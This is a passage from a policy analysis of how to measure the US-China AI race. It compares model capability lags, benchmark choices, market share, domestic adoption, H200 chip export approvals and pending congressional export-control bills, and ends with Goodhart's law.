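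These figures don't clearly show whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four between its two studies. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind, which looks like progress for China. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

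DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
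| Fixing software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics test is saturated: the best models get nearly everything right, so none can pull ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro also beat Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 92% on it. An analyst who used only this test would conclude that China had caught up with Anthropic. SemiAnalysis handles this problem by dividing the period since 2022 into eras and comparing open and closed models on the tests that mattered in each.

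The software test and the science test are public, so developers can practice for them, and their questions can end up in training data by accident. CAISI built PortBench and has not released it, and only a few outsiders have seen the ARC puzzles. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. This difference is consistent with open-weight developers tuning their models to well-known tests, but it doesn't prove that they do, because private tests may also cover harder or more unusual work. Either way, the private tests are the better guide for a government that wants to know how a Chinese model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

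Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it reported 35 tests. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). It included a test of whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

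Both sets of results can be right, since the lag differs by subject. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. That is a lag of six to seven months, though Mantell and Stewart note that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about pictures of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

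In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a shorter gap in hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated computer networks, a lag of roughly four months.

Most comparisons also ignore cost. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. The Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index at 60% of the price. Someone with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model five times for every three runs of the more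 expensive one. If they can easily check the answers, as they can by testing code, the extra attempts may make up for some of the lag.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates depend on release dates, but developers have working models before they release them. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed it on Epoch AI's index. The lag at o3's level was already about eight months measured from the release, or a year measured from the announcement, although the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

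More cautious releases shorten the measured lead. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and the public on October 13. The voluntary government access in Trump's June order could delay a release by up to 30 days. If every American developer delayed its releases by a month for this reason and Chinese developers did not, the measured lead would fall by a month, even though Chinese developers had not caught up at all. An official target based on public release dates would penalize companies for taking part in the government's own security program.

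The government could ask American companies about their unreleased models, but Chinese companies have unreleased models too and are unlikely to describe them to CAISI. Comparing the best unreleased American model with the best released Chinese one would make the lead look longer than it is.

Comparing only open-weight models can also cause confusion about which country leads. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, scored 323 on the Progress Index, the highest of any American open-weight model but below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. On December 3, by Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier and Kimi was 93 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead in open-weight models but about three months behind overall.

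Comparing open-weight models with closed ones will stop working as a measure of China's position if Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of their best models. In 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Leaving it out of the comparison made almost no difference then, because it scored 145.28 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's best open-weight model scored 145.26. But Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers it chose because the weights were public. To test a closed model, it would have to send its private test questions to a Chinese company's servers, and the questions might not stay private.

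### The same lead in months, but a wider gap

The faster AI improves, the more a month of lead is worth. If the frontier gains v points a year and the follower is L months behind, the gap in ability is roughly v × L/12 points. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning had improved by 6 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year for reasoning models. The frontier has moved even faster lately. It went from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. A constant lag of seven months would mean:

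| Progress at the frontier | Gap after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 8.2 points |
| 19 points a year | 11 points |

A president whose target was a seven-month lead would report no change across the three rows, even though the gap in ability more than tripled. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but they caution that it is only one data point.

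The gap in task length also depends on how fast models improve. Mozilla calculates that with a lead of 4.4 months, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, because the length they can handle doubles every five and a half months. If it doubled every three months, the same lead would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mozilla also found that the length open-weight models can handle was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though few trends in AI last that long without changing.

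Frontier models also improve in jumps, which can make a large gap look like a short lag. Suppose the best American score stays at 150 for six months, then a new American model scores 160, and the next day a Chinese developer releases a model that scores 151. No American model had reached 151 until the day before, so the lag is one day, but the Chinese model is 9 points behind. Something similar seems to affect the real figures. Epoch AI put the lag for open-weight models in early 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight months apart.

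CAISI draws a smooth trend line through each country's best models, which reduces the effect of the jumps. So part of the difference between its eight-month estimate and Epoch AI's four-month estimate may come from how the lag is calculated, in addition to the different tests. Publishing the gap in points alongside the lag in months would let readers see when the two are inconsistent.

### Distillation and limited chips

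Distillation shortens the lag, but a developer that relies on it alone stays behind, because it can collect a stronger model's answers only after getting access to that model and then needs time to train on them. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher quoted in BestHub's *Six Charts Reveal Where the US Leads and China Holds Advantages*, thinks distillation may explain part of how Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Wang also credits it with keeping Chinese developers close for a while.

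Nobody outside the companies knows how many months distillation takes off the lead. A distilled model may do well on the kinds of questions its developer copied and worse on unfamiliar ones. That would produce the pattern in CAISI's scores, but so would tuning a model to public tests.

Limited access to chips has lengthened China's lag, but by less than the difference in chips would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 calculations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 16 times as many. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking came out only three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 to GPT-5's 150. One likely reason is that a follower can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments.

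Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that Chinese developers can also keep up by building larger models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Lambert contrasts it with DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the frontier because DeepSeek quickly adopted reasoning. He thinks Moonshot came close by improving everything developers already knew how to improve, from data to architecture. That approach needs a lot of compute, so the rental restrictions of November 2026 should hurt it more than they would have hurt R1. The effect will take time to show up in the lag, because developers can still release models they trained before the rule.

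American companies could make distillation harder by keeping their best models private. This might increase their real lead, but it would shrink the measured lead because the release dates would be later.

### What a lead in months leaves out

Comparing only each country's best model doesn't show how many good models each country has. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was behind the leading American models, but saw a sign of growing depth in China, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026, three Chinese developers released the three leading open-weight models within a week. A country with one excellent developer can have the same lead as a country with five, but it would lose more if that developer failed.

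A lead also matters only for work that the follower's models can't yet do. Mozilla found that both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, which include most of what office workers ask of AI. Lambert (Interconnects) argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. Companies that need the hardest tasks done will pay for the leading model, and many others, including American companies, will choose the cheaper one.

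A model's military value depends on how quickly the armed forces put it to use. Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models, but its military takes 12 months to field each one and China's takes four. American forces would then be using models two months behind those of Chinese forces. None of the indexes measures these delays, and CAISI's five subjects don't include coordinating drones or planning supplies for a war. Hacking is the subject closest to military use, and on some tests the American lead in hacking looks longer than the lead in general ability.

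Even in hacking, a model can be months behind and still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the American frontier in hacking when Epoch AI gave it the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Working backward from the fixes, the model built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

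## Market share and everyday use as measures

The United States could lead China in both computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, and model capability, measured in months, while most of the world used Chinese AI or American companies made little use of what American developers had built. Market share and adoption are rival measures based on use. Market share is the portion of the world's AI use that runs on one country's products, and adoption is the spread of AI into ordinary work at home.

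### "The metric is market share"

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, came closer than anyone else in the administration to defining victory. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he told a conference in September 2025 that he wanted most of the world to use the American AI stack and that "the metric is market share." "Most" implies a threshold of one half. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Axios considers that aspirational because Chinese use is especially hard to track.

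Analysts could also count chips, revenue or users. Figures from BCG (2026), a consulting firm, show how far apart the first three counts can be:

- **Chips:** BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China. China's share of the two countries' total would then be 11%.
- **Tokens:** BCG projected that China would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026.
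- **Revenue:** In May, a million tokens cost $1.71 from China's top model, Kimi K2.6, and $11.25 from GPT-5.5. If each country sold the same number of tokens at those prices, China would earn 13% of the money. To earn half, it would have to sell 87% of the tokens.

China can process half of the tokens with far fewer chips because a small model needs much less calculation per token than a large one, and because many American chips are used for training or advertising. A high token count can also be a sign of waste. In November the software company Salesforce set a monthly token limit for every job in the company. If its employees now do the same work with fewer tokens, Salesforce is using AI more efficiently, but the American share of tokens falls.

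Home markets distort the worldwide share as well. BCG describes each country's frontier models as either unavailable in the other or under growing political scrutiny there. Apple, for example, works with Alibaba on AI for its Chinese customers and with OpenAI everywhere else. If China handles half of the world's tokens on its own models, the American share can't exceed half even if American companies win every customer outside China. The United States would then fail by Krishnan's standard, for a reason that has little to do with how well it competes. The American share of the market outside both countries would be a fairer measure.

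### Use without revenue

The vacation rental company Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Qwen is open-weight, so Airbnb could download it for free and run it on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb has paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Each way of counting market share would record the assistant differently:

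| Count | How the assistant would appear |
|---|---|
| Chips | American use, if the servers contain Nvidia chips |
| Tokens, by the model's origin | Chinese use, though Alibaba has no way to count it |
| Users | Airbnb's customers, who may not know which model is answering |
| Revenue | Income for the company that runs the servers, and nothing for Alibaba |

The details come from an investigation by two House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the committees on homeland security and on China. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on November 20, also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that the companies largely did. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind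 six Chinese ones.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding software, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs, so its total spending on all 25 could be as little as $125,000.

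In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare these models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think models could be worse because companies can rename them and build them into other products, where they are hard to find.

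The Cursor case supports the claim about hidden models, but the evidence on dependence is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system would take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. No carrier could have replaced its radio towers that quickly. The risk would be greater if a customer came to rely on new versions and the developer then changed the terms. The chairmen report that some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so more of this use may eventually produce revenue.

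The chairmen also worry about the models' security. They cite research, described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the chairmen acknowledge, but it would not fix the insecure code.

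Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the 12 recommendations. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and start an American open-weight program. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Analysts could then see which products contain Chinese models, which would help them measure market share.

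### Downloads

Nobody can count how much models are used on private servers, so people often count downloads instead. The House chairmen found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, published in The News, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama in total downloads, according to Hugging Face, which hosts both.

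Downloads are weak evidence of use. A student might download a model and never run it, a company's software might download the same model every night, and Airbnb could serve all its guests from a single copy. The count also leaves out closed models, which nobody can download. Since the best American models are closed, Chinese models' 41% share of downloads covers only the part of the market where American companies compete least. It does show that developers looking for a free model often choose a Chinese one.

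The News also repeats "some estimates" that around 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models. Without a definition of "use", that figure is weak evidence, because a startup that tested Qwen for an afternoon and one that runs its whole product on it would both count.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) connects the spread of these models to China's industrial strength. According to Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026), the commission sees a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" that lets China challenge American companies despite its limited access to chips. If so, market share would be an early sign of future strength as well as a result of past success. But a developer learns much less from a model running on a customer's private servers than from one it runs itself, so free downloads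 are a slow way to gain that advantage.

### Selling the American stack abroad

Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argue in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that the United States could build the world's most advanced AI and still lose the global market. They describe the frontier as a premium segment with few sales. Most buyers in poorer countries need something affordable that works in the local language and on limited infrastructure, and they often need a loan to pay for it. Once they have trained staff and built software around one supplier's system, switching becomes expensive. BCG adds that China is now the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South and has built, financed or operated more than a third of Africa's commercial ports. A government that already deals with Chinese lenders and builders may find Chinese AI the easiest to buy.

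The Commerce Department's export program is the administration's main attempt to win foreign customers. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, US officials then present the packages they approve to buyers abroad.

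Companies could apply from April through June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times what the department had expected. It also reports officials' warnings that the Commerce and State departments are short of staff for the work.

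The department named the first 33 groups on November 16. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, American diplomats will offer the groups' packages from a "menu", and any package a foreign buyer picks will receive faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. A second phase opens for applications on November 30 and lets companies request help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

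The results so far are a count of American sellers, but market share depends on foreign buyers and on whether the program produces sales that would not have happened otherwise. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the government could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If one of those governments signs a new contract, it will be hard to tell whether the program made a difference.

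Selling one layer of the AI stack doesn't guarantee sales of the others. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) that it would allow Qatar to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. The deal should increase the American share of the chip market, but customers of Qatar's data centers could use those chips to run Qwen, a Chinese model.

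A large market share may also be worth less on the terms the administration is offering. Muhaj and Kennedy quote Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, promising foreign governments AI infrastructure that they would control: "They build it; it's yours." That appeals to governments that fear dependence on Washington, but the more control the customer has, the less influence the United States gains from the sale. The White House wanted the largest ecosystem in order to gain influence over standards.

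Buyers also want to know that they will keep their access. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model to the public, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. According to BCG, this made the model unavailable to every customer. Three months earlier, Muhaj and Kennedy had written that governments don't build critical systems on suppliers with unstable rules. They were thinking mainly of hardware controls. On that subject, Krishnan and Anthropic's chief executive disagree about whether selling chips to China helps or hurts the American share.

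### Why adoption at home might matter more

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can use and which improve with use. Ding argues that the larger gains go to the country that spreads such a technology through the most industries, which can take decades. He disputes a common view of history, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industry and collecting its profits.

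In the late 19th century, for example, German companies dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories, and the many ordinary mechanical engineers who knew how to use them. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American companies used computers across more of the economy.

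A small lead in model quality can matter less than a large lead in adoption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American models save 30% of the time on any work where people use them, and American companies use them for 20% of their work. The total saving is 6%. If Chinese models save only 20% but Chinese companies use them for half of their work, the total saving is 10%. To match that without wider use, American developers would have to build models that save 50% of the time on the work where people use them.

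Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, apply Ding's argument to the present and conclude that China "may be years ahead" in both deployment and public trust. They cite a 2025 poll in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. In their view, Americans will resist AI at work until they see independent safety tests, transparent rules and help for workers who lose out, so safeguards would speed up adoption. Trust probably matters less for a system like Airbnb's assistant, whose customers don't know about the model behind it, than for one that a hospital asks its nurses to rely on.

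Ding himself had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about China, arguing in 2023 that it was much better at producing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy, and that people who judged it by its research overestimated its strength. Someone can therefore accept his theory and still think the United States is ahead by his measure.

*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in *American Affairs*, makes the related criticism that Americans grade the race by "our own preferred rubric" of model benchmarks, the scale of data center construction and timelines to AGI. The first two are the measures in the proposed objective. Chinese planners set other goals, such as 1,000 AI agents for industry and 500 demonstration projects in sectors like steel and aerospace by 2027. This is a fair warning against complacency, but China also chose its own rubric, and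 a country short of chips has good reason to prefer measures that don't require many of them.

### What the adoption figures show

Company surveys of AI use give very different results depending on whom they ask and how. Klaassen and McDonald write that 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have integrated AI into their work. The US Census Bureau's figure for American businesses was just under 10% in August 2025. It surveys about 1.2 million businesses, including many small ones such as restaurants and plumbers, and at the time it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Executives at large companies will say yes much more often if asked whether anyone there uses AI for anything. Comparing a Census-style figure for the United States with a survey of executives at large Chinese companies would show a large Chinese lead that might not exist.

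The software company SAS avoided this problem in 2024 by asking 1,600 managers in several countries the same questions. In China, 83% said their organizations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States. But 24% of the Americans said they had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese. These answers are too old to show who leads in 2026, but a new survey could use the same design.

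BCG's projection that China will account for more than half of the world's tokens is the most striking recent evidence of Chinese adoption. China has about 17% of the world's people, so this would mean about five times as many tokens per person as elsewhere. Low prices may explain part of the difference, because companies use more AI when it is nearly free, including for work that isn't worth much. Chinese cities give companies vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute for training models, and Hangzhou pays developers a bonus for products used in manufacturing. According to the House chairmen, China's leading developers are running heavy losses with state support.

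China's robots are easier to count than its tokens, but sources still conflict on how many it has per worker. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Klaassen and McDonald write that it has passed Germany and Japan in robots per factory worker, while BCG puts it at half the American level. Both claims can't be right, because Germany and Japan have more robots per worker than the United States does. The difference probably comes from the number of workers each source uses. Klaassen and McDonald give China 105 million manufacturing workers, and the International Federation of Robotics counts about 2 million industrial robots there. That makes roughly 190 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with about 300 in the United States. Their own count of workers therefore puts China behind all three countries. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and contain little AI.

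Klaassen and McDonald describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as a place where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy. In the university's original study, the patients were also AI programs, and the 93% was a score on medical exam questions. Klaassen and McDonald report that the system has since moved into real hospitals in Beijing, but the 93% doesn't measure how well it works there.

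China's main official target is hard to interpret. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the 70% goal for 2027 as "deep integration" of AI in six areas, while BCG describes it as the penetration of smart devices and AI agents. China could meet BCG's version through sales of phones with AI assistants, without any change in how its factories work. Local officials also have a reason to report good news, since they win promotion through visible achievements in the sectors Beijing favors. Chinese adoption may still be high, but outsiders can't yet say with confidence whether it is higher than American adoption, or by how much.

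### Whether adoption follows capability

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide use and the integration of AI into physical systems will matter more. A defender of the American bet could reply that companies adopt AI once it can do something valuable, so the country with the best models will eventually get the most useful adoption.

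Good evidence supports part of this reply. Customers pay more than six times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for Kimi K2.6, which they probably wouldn't do if the cheaper model served them equally well. The three largest American cloud companies hold more than $1.4 trillion in contracts for future revenue, a significant part of it from AI. If the House chairmen are right that much of China's progress depends on abilities taken from American models, Chinese adoption has also followed American capability.

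A model can be widely adopted without being the best available. Smalley reports that companies choose Chinese models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customize. Airbnb needs a model that can answer guests' questions, and once several models can do that, it can choose among them on price and flexibility. This fits Lambert's argument that a task gets much cheaper once an open model can do it. Having better models therefore helps adoption mainly in tasks that cheaper models can't yet do well.

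Airbnb's assistant would count as a success for American adoption but a loss of American market share. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an interest in saying so, but a company that gives up a free model must pay for another or do without. A cheap American open-weight model that worked as well would let companies like Airbnb switch without using less AI. Amazon released Ergo, its strongest candidate so far, 11 days after the chairmen published their report.

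## What happens when the measures conflict or become targets

Sales of advanced American chips to China make the measures conflict, as Airbnb's use of Qwen did, but with much higher stakes. Each sale raises the American share of the chip market, but it also gives Chinese developers more compute and may help them catch up in models. An official who had to increase market share and protect the lead couldn't tell from the measures whether to approve a sale. The government could resolve the conflict by making one measure its target, but a measure tends to become less informative once budgets and careers depend on it.

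### What one sale does to each measure

In January 2026, a month after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China, the Commerce Department began reviewing each application for such sales instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a company's sales of each chip to China can't exceed half of that chip's US sales, and the Treasury collects a 25% tariff.

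IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think tank brief, estimates that the limit still allows about 890,000 chips. By the end of May the department had approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so delivering all of these chips would add roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents to the nearly 2 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. China's compute would grow by about 45%. If nothing else changed, the American lead in compute would fall from 8 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. The other measures would move in different directions:

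| Measure | Effect of delivering the chips |
|---|---|
| American share of chip sales | Rises |
| American share of tokens, by the model's origin | Falls, if Chinese companies run Chinese models on the chips |
| American data center capacity | No change, or a loss if American buyers would otherwise have had the chips |
| Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Falls |
| Lead time of American models | Probably shortens |

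Market share can be measured in chip sales or in tokens, so an official who knows only that the metric is market share still doesn't know what to do.

Very few of the chips have reached China. The committee's records use the label "Approved, not shipped". In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

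Those 20,000 chips amount to about 1% of China's compute, a trivial share of national capacity, but they could matter more for the lead in models. If 10,000 H200s ran at 40% of their peak speed for three months, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 calculations, seven times as many as Epoch AI estimates it took to train Kimi K2 Thinking. How much that shortens the lead depends on whether the developer was short of chips, and ByteDance already rents many abroad.

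Beijing is holding back the rest. It approves imports case by case, and each company must keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. An unpowered chip counts as an American sale but adds nothing to anyone's working capacity.

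### The arguments for and against selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero and that American export policy has largely backfired. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he argues that giving up such a large market speeds China's push for self-sufficiency, while staying in it would extend the reach of the American AI stack. He also cites tax revenue and American jobs (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). He still told reporters that American customers should have "the best and the most and first" (The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*).

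The White House makes a narrower case for the deal. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from it and said the sales would support American jobs. David Sacks said in December 2025 that the idea was to take market share from Huawei by selling China older chips, and that Beijing seemed to have figured this out.

Supporters of controls think compute is what China most lacks. IAPS concludes that exports on the permitted scale would seriously boost Chinese frontier AI. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that American companies shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines the same risk and estimates that the rule could permit up to a million exports. Another objection is military. All four Chinese companies highlighted in the House committee's report are on the Pentagon's list of companies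 with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

Huang's claim that China already has enough chips is hard to believe, since Rhodium Group notes that Chinese developers keep complaining of a shortage. His argument about self-sufficiency is more serious, because Chinese companies might buy fewer Huawei chips if they could get Nvidia's. But in 2026 they could have bought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and their government stopped them. Beijing apparently wants a domestic chip industry regardless of what Washington allows.

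That also weakens the alarm about sales, since China gets no 45% boost from chips it won't import. But Beijing may be deliberately letting in enough Nvidia chips to help its leading developers and too few to hurt Huawei. The United States would then gain little market share and still lose some of its lead.

By one estimate, the rental restrictions of November 2026 target about as much compute as the department had approved for sale a few months earlier. If the aim is to keep control of compute, restricting rentals while allowing sales is backwards, because a cloud company can cut off a renter but Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold.

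### Congress writes capacity into a bill

As of December 9, 2026, Congress was on track to tighten the controls within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defense bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which together target sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked Congress in November to leave chip controls out again to avoid harming the industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

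Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers and advocates, Congress became more likely to act after news that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. New estimates of the American lead had little to do with the change. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but said his company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), which is close to a direct rejection of the market-share test that White House advisers have proposed.

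The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by three Republican and three Democratic senators, would go further and make capacity a legal test. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every license for chips scoring 21,000 or more on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000. The department could still license H200s, but only after certifying that each sale would not harm the American advantage over China in "total nationally installed processing power capacity."

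Taken literally, the senators' capacity requirement would rule out almost any chip sale to a data center in China, because every chip put into service there reduces the American advantage. The exception would be a chip that replaced one China would have obtained anyway. The department would also have to assess how each sale affected American market share in models, cloud services and chips, but approval would not require a good result, so it would depend on capacity when the two measures conflicted.

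The April text also called for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which would have to determine whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Nvidia and its critics disagree mainly over this question. The department would have to deny all the licenses until two weeks after Congress received the strategy. Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presents the act as writing Trump's H200 rule into law, although the April text would also have canceled licenses already issued under that rule. The ban on the strongest chips had no end date in April, but The Business Times describes the measure now before Congress as blocking Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

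### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. British officials had relied on a stable link between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but the link failed when they used it to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

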